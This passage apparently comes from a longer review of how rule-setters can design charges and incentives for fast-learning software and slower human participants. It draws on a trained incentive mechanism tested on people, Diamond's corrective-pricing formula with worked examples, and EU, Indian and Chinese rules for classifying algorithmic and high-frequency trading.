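In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) went further than the other studies by testing their incentives on people. They trained an artificial institution, which they call a mechanism, in two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated participants learned to respond to a fixed mechanism. In the outer loop, the mechanism changed to improve its total result over the whole learning period, so a scheme that worked well only after everyone had adjusted would score badly.

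The researchers first tested the mechanism in 12 simple games with one participant. It matched the best of several standard strategies in 11 of them and did clearly better in the prisoner's dilemma.

They then studied a game in which four participants each received a different amount of money and chose how much of it to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and the mechanism determined each participant's share. If it divided the fund equally, a participant who put in £1 would get back only 40p, so each had a reason to keep the money. If it paid participants in proportion to what they put in, each £1 would return £1.60.

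Under the proportional rule, everyone does best by contributing everything, which also produces the highest possible total. No other rule can beat that in the long run, but the trained mechanism did better over the learning period. Its advantage must therefore have come from helping participants increase their contributions sooner.

An incentive scheme can partly determine how fast its participants learn, as well as what they learn. In the simulation, participants changed their behaviour in proportion to how much they stood to gain. Under the proportional payout rule, a participant who started with £1 could gain up to 60p by contributing, while one who started with 30p could gain only 18p. At the simulated learning rate, ten rounds would raise the share that the richer participant contributed by 60 percentage points, but the poorer one's share by only 18. A mechanism could speed up the poorer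 participant's learning by offering them a steeper reward.

Balaguer and colleagues recruited 236 groups of four people online to play the same game. Each group completed a tutorial and a practice game with equal division, then played ten rounds under each of two mechanisms. Participants received bonuses that depended on their results. The trained mechanism again did better than the alternatives, although it had learned only from simulated participants.

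The test had serious gaps. When people dropped out, the researchers replaced their choices with random ones and removed these from the analysis. This affected 39 per cent of responses, so many of the remaining participants had played alongside random choices. No group mixed people with machines. The mechanism also stayed fixed while people played, so the experiment tested whether a scheme designed for learners suits people, but not how they cope when the scheme keeps changing.

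Training such a mechanism on people would be impractical anyway. In the resource game, training took 50,000 rounds (5,000 outer updates of ten rounds each), even though that version could calculate exactly how the simulated participants would learn. A version that could not do this, tested in the simpler games, needed 128 million learning steps per game.

### When speeds are unknown or unequal

Very little research deals directly with setting rules for fast and slow learners at once. Recent work has made more progress on learners whose preferences or learning rules are unknown.

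Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) prove in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that a leader who knows only that a learner has the no-regret guarantee cannot always steer it to the outcome the leader most prefers. Some algorithms with that guarantee respond in ways that hide their payoffs. The leader can steer the learner if it knows the learner's type of algorithm and learning rate, or if the learner has only two actions and improves its payoff at every step.

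The leader in that study can influence the learner only through its own moves. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) shows that a rule-setter who also makes payments can work out the preferences of any no-regret learners without knowing in detail how they behave. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses payments to steer large populations whose preferences are unknown. These guarantees are about the long run, so they offer limited help to a marketplace that wants to know whether its shopkeepers will adjust this year.

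*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that a delay in punishing unwanted behaviour can make a stable situation unstable. Each participant in its simulations has its own learning rate, but the proof assumes that participants are identical. The paper also studies how late an institution responds, not how often it changes its rules.

A rule-setter may be able to speed up slow learners instead of waiting for them. *Adaptive Participation Under Statically Equivalent Incentives in Distributed Demand Response Systems* (2026) simulated schemes that reward electricity users for adjusting their demand, and compared theoretically equivalent incentives with different structures. To reach full participation reliably within 8,000 rounds, a linear incentive had to be about three times as large as one with a threshold. After 96,000 rounds, the structure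 no longer mattered. It also made no difference when participants had full information and did not have to learn from experience. Telling people clearly what each choice would earn them could therefore let a rule-setter revise its scheme sooner.

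## Should machines and people face the same charge?

If machines and people cause the same harm, they should normally face the same charge, even if one group learns much faster. When their harms differ, a single charge is a compromise, and a rule-setter who relies on early data will set it to suit whichever group responds first. Separate charges avoid this compromise but require a test to tell machines from people. Stock market regulators have the most experience with such tests, but theirs mostly measure how fast a trader sends orders, not how fast it learns, and traders can get around some of them.

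### The best single charge

Economists have long recommended charging people for the harm they do to others, such as the delay a driver causes on a busy road. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, asked what to charge when people do different amounts of harm but all have to pay the same price. In the simplest case, the best charge is the average harm, weighted by how strongly each group responds to price:

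$$t^* = \frac{\sum_i r_i\,e_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the harm group *i* does per unit, such as a trip or an order, and *rᵢ* is the number of units it gives up when the charge rises by one. A group that barely responds gets little weight, because a higher charge would hardly reduce the harm it does.

Diamond wrote about congestion, not software, so the following application and its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose machines do harm of 1 per trip and have a response of 10, while people do harm of 5 and have a response of 1. The best single charge is

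$$\frac{10 \times 1 + 1 \times 5}{10 + 1} \approx 1.36$$

The best charge is close to the harm machines do and far below the harm people do. If people later respond as strongly as machines, the best charge rises to 3.

A slow learner can easily look like someone who doesn't care about the price. With the 30-day half-life from the earlier examples and an eventual response of 10, the response is only about 1 after four or five days and 5 after a month. Using those early responses, the formula gives charges of about 1.4 and 2.3, both too low for the long run.

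If demand follows a straight line, the loss from charging a group the wrong amount is half its response times the square of the error. Once both groups have fully adjusted, the losses are:

| | Machines | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single charge of 1.36** | 0.7 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| **Single charge of 3** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Separate charges of 1 and 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the early charge removes 40 per cent of the loss, and only separate charges remove the rest.

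An early charge can also be too high for people. If machines caused harm of 5 and people caused harm of 1, a charge based on the early data would be 4.64, and people would pay almost five times the harm they caused. But if both groups caused harm of 2, the best charge would be 2 however they responded. A difference in learning speed alone therefore does not justify separate charges.

### What the formula leaves out

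Struyven's MIT teaching notes, *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (2012), derive the formula by assuming that each person's demand depends only on the price. The rule-setter also has to return the revenue in payments that do not depend on how much anyone uses.

Struyven calls the assumption about demand "quite inappropriate for congestion problems", because drivers also care how busy the road is. In a two-person example from the notes, the best charge is zero, even though each person's use harms the other. The first person responds to the price, and the second mainly to crowding. Without a charge, the first uses 0.25 units and the second 0.075. Adding a charge of 0.1 to a price of 1 cuts the first person's use to about 0.21, but the second responds to the extra space by using more, about 0.09.

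Diamond found that the charge should be lower if those who do the most harm respond weakly to price and strongly to congestion. Slow-learning drivers might fit this description because they may notice an empty road before they work out whether the toll is worth paying. A toll that keeps machines off the road could therefore attract these drivers.

The formula also treats each group's response as a fixed number, although today's charge affects what people learn. A commuter who would save only pennies by changing route has little reason to explore the alternatives. If the rule-setter sets a low charge because people respond weakly, they may go on responding weakly, and each new measurement will seem to confirm that the charge was right. People might learn faster under a higher initial charge, but they would also pay more while learning. To weigh these effects, a rule-setter needs to know how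 the charge changes people's learning speed, which the formula leaves out.

Even a charge that exactly equals the harm may not lead to a good outcome. *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes* (2021) shows that participants can get stuck in a bad equilibrium if, once a resource is busy, each extra user adds less harm than the last. On a completely jammed road, for instance, one more car may add little delay. A toll equal to that delay would be low, so few drivers would have a reason to leave, even though everyone would be better off if many did. No other tax fully solves the problem when the rule-setter does not know the demand in advance.

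### How regulators identify machines

The table compares four tests. The EU's speed limits come from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016). The EU's broader definition of algorithmic trading comes from the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) by ESMA, its financial markets regulator. India's rule comes from *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) by SEBI, its securities regulator. Yang's *China's New Regulations on Programme Trading* (2026) summarises the Chinese rules.

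| | Who is caught | Who is exempt | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-frequency trading** | Firms trading for themselves that average at least 2 messages a second in one instrument, or 4 across an exchange | Firms trading only for clients; trading in illiquid instruments | The firm needs authorisation |
| **EU, algorithmic trading** | Firms whose software decides any part of an order, such as its price or timing | Firms whose software only passes orders on or alerts a trader | Testing and risk controls |
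| **India, self-built retail programs** | Investors whose program exceeds 10 orders a second | Investors with slower programs | Registration with the exchange |
| **China, high-frequency share trading** | Accounts with over 300 orders and cancellations in a second, or over 20,000 in a day | Slower accounts, though they still have to report program trading | Extra reporting, closer monitoring and possible higher fees |

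These thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. The EU's threshold of 4 messages a second amounts to about 122,000 over a trading day of eight and a half hours. A Chinese account reaches its daily limit at 20,000, an average of about 1.4 a second over a four-hour trading day. An Indian investor could run a program that sends 9 orders a second all day, about 200,000 in total, without registering it.

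None of the tests measures learning, so a program that follows a fixed rule for years counts as high-frequency if it sends enough messages, while one that retrains every night but trades twice a day does not.

The EU's high-frequency test also requires equipment designed to reduce delays and a system that handles orders without human intervention. About 60 per cent of share trading by volume met the test in 2018 and 2019, according to ESMA's *Final report on algorithmic trading* (2021). Many respondents to ESMA's consultation thought the test covered too many firms, and some wanted to exempt market makers. Others wanted to extend it to trading for clients, but ESMA left the test unchanged.

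The broader EU definition does even less to distinguish between professional traders. Trading counts as algorithmic even if a person approves every order before it goes out, and ESMA says professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Exchanges must also be able to identify algorithmic orders, the algorithm behind each one and the person who initiated it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series*.

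India tags orders from far more people than it requires to register. Every order that a client's program sends through a broker's software connection counts as algorithmic and carries a tag, even below 10 orders a second, according to the National Stock Exchange's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Algorithmic orders may not be market orders, so someone who writes a short script to buy shares once a month can't use market orders, although manual traders can. Investors who register their own program may share it only with their spouse, dependent children and dependent parents. Companies that sell trading programs have to register every strategy, whatever its speed, according to *Update 06 May 2025* (2025) from the broker Zerodha. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026, under a later circular from SEBI (2025).

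Recent laws on pricing software do not depend on the software's speed. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, restricts pricing methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data. It does not cover a seller whose program nobody else uses. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act makes businesses tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but a program that considers only costs and rivals' prices is exempt.

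### What separate charges could achieve

Separate charges are most valuable when the two groups do very different amounts of harm. If both groups have the same response *r*, and their harms differ by Δ, the best single charge causes a loss of

$$\frac{r\,\Delta^2}{4}$$

With a response of 10 and harms of 1 and 5, the loss is 40, as in the earlier table. If the harms were 1 and 1.5, the loss would be only about 0.6, and a system for telling the groups apart would probably cost more than it saved.

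A separate scheme also lets a marketplace close loopholes in the fees for automated sellers without making shopkeepers learn new rules. This may be a stronger reason for separate schemes than the need to charge the two groups different amounts, since it applies even when both do the same harm.

Chinese regulators gave a different reason in a 2024 draft, which proposed higher fees for high-frequency traders to offset the advantages of algorithmic trading, according to Yicai's *China Mulls Reining in Algorithmic Stock Trading* (2024). Diamond's formula does not support this reasoning, because an advantage isn't necessarily a harm. A market maker that uses its speed to offer investors better prices has an advantage over slower traders, but charging it more could make those investors worse off, as seems to have happened with Canada's message fee.

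Fairness can still justify different charges. Sheshinski (2004), in *On atmosphere externality and corrective taxes*, considers a kind of harm for which a uniform tax would normally be best. If society also wants to redistribute income, it needs personal taxes, which depend partly on each household's income and how strongly its demand responds. But software use is a poor substitute for income, because software users include pension funds trading for retired workers and Indian investors who write their own programs.

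### Staying below the threshold

A threshold that changes the charge on every message gives traders a strong reason not to cross it. Suppose a trader earns 1 cent per message, and a hypothetical exchange charges 0.3 cents for every message an account sends in a day if the total exceeds 20,000. A trader who would like to send 24,000 messages earns $168 after the charge, but $200 by stopping at 20,000. Stopping at 20,000 also earns more for anyone who would otherwise send any larger number up to about 28,600.

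Charging only for messages above the limit, as Norway and Italy did, removes this jump. The trader then earns $228 by sending 24,000 messages and has no reason to stop at 20,000. But it could still avoid the charge by splitting the messages between two accounts. This is an obvious risk in China, where the limits apply to single accounts. Chinese exchanges can also classify other cases as high-frequency trading, according to Simmons & Simmons' *CSRC's New Rules on Programme Trading in China*, so they do not have to accept an artificial split.

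Regulators have tried to block other ways around the rules. The EU counts messages a firm sends on behalf of others if the firm has arranged its trades to avoid dealing on its own account. A draft Chinese rule for futures would punish brokers who compensate high-frequency traders for higher fees, according to Yicai Global's *China's Futures Exchanges Won't Lower High-Frequency Trading Fees*. Without such a rule, a broker could refund the charge to keep a valuable client, and the client would have no reason to slow down.

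There is little direct evidence of evasion. Risk.net's *China programme trading rules to boost futures market* reports that futures firms could adjust their strategies to avoid the high-frequency category, but this is a prediction. China's share markets provide better evidence of changed behaviour. Xinhua's *China to draw "red line" on algorithmic trading* (2024) reports that, by the end of June 2024, the number of high-frequency accounts had fallen by more than 20 per cent in a year, to just over 1,600, and the behaviour that triggers monitoring for abnormal trading had fallen by nearly 60 per cent in three months.

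Extra fees cannot have caused those falls directly, because regulators were still planning the fees. Traders may have expected tighter rules or found fewer trading opportunities. The account figures do not show how many traders left and how many slowed down or split their orders. Slowing down is not necessarily evasion, because the Chinese exchanges want traders to send fewer orders and leave them in place for longer, as Huanqiu's *沪深交易所7月7日起对程序化交易实行实时监控* (2025) explains.

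In India, the registration threshold probably changed little for many investors who write their own programs. The broker Zerodha already limited its clients to 10 orders a second, according to its *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations*. A threshold set at a limit that brokers already enforce is easy to comply with but does little to change behaviour.

### The trouble with labels

Someone has to check who belongs in which group. In the EU, firms assess themselves at least once a month. They can ask an exchange to estimate their message rate, but the exchange counts only messages the firm has identified as algorithmic, according to ESMA's *High-Frequency Trading (HFT) technique* (2017). An independent check might not give a clear answer. ESMA's *HFT activity in EU equity markets* (2014) found that a method based on a firm's main business and one based on how long its orders last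 gave widely differing estimates of high-frequency trading.

Even an accurate label can group together participants who do different amounts of harm. The hedge fund association AIMA argued that China should judge traders by their conduct and its effect on the market, not only by their strategy or label, according to Zawya's *China publishes rules to regulate computer-driven program trading*. AIMA's members have an interest in lower fees, but the argument is consistent with Diamond's formula, which depends on harm. An Oxford thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), disputes the EU's assumption that simple programs that carry out orders are less risky than other algorithms. If the thesis is right, the label is also wrong about the risk.

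People can also change groups by handing their decisions to software. If machines pay 1 per trip and people pay 5, anyone who does this saves 4. In the laboratory, more than half of the sellers who could delegate their pricing did so without a discount. Delegation reduces harm if the software behaves better than the person would, for example by avoiding crowded roads. If the person still takes the same trip at the same time, the discount lowers what they pay without reducing harm.

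A higher charge for machines has the opposite effect, and may discourage people from using software that would help them keep up. This matters more as automation spreads beyond large firms. China's top securities regulator, Wu Qing, said in June 2026 that some individual investors now trade by program too (Yiu, 2026, *China will enhance regulation of programme trading*).

### Charging for what participants do

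A rule-setter can often avoid having to classify anyone as a machine or a person by charging for the harmful action itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014) lets exchanges vary their fees for cancelled orders according to how long each order lasted. Countries may also let exchanges charge more for a cancelled order than for a completed one. Under such a scheme, a person who cancels an order after an hour could pay almost nothing, while a program that cancels one after a few milliseconds could pay much more. Both face the same fee schedule, so neither could pay less by claiming to be the other.

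This works only if the exchange can observe the harm, or something closely linked to it. It also does not help people who need longer to adjust. A temporary credit based on past use could help them. Suppose a marketplace introduces a charge of £1 per order. It could give a shopkeeper who placed 100 orders a month last year a credit of £100 a month for the first six months. If the shopkeeper kept placing 100 orders a month, the credit would cover the charge. Cutting back to 80 would leave the shopkeeper £20 a month better off, so the incentive to adjust would be as strong as without the credit.

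The marketplace could offer the same credit to automated sellers, so it would not need to identify them. But it would have to base the credit on orders placed before it announced the scheme. Otherwise a fast-learning program could place extra orders to earn a larger credit, long before most shopkeepers noticed this was possible.
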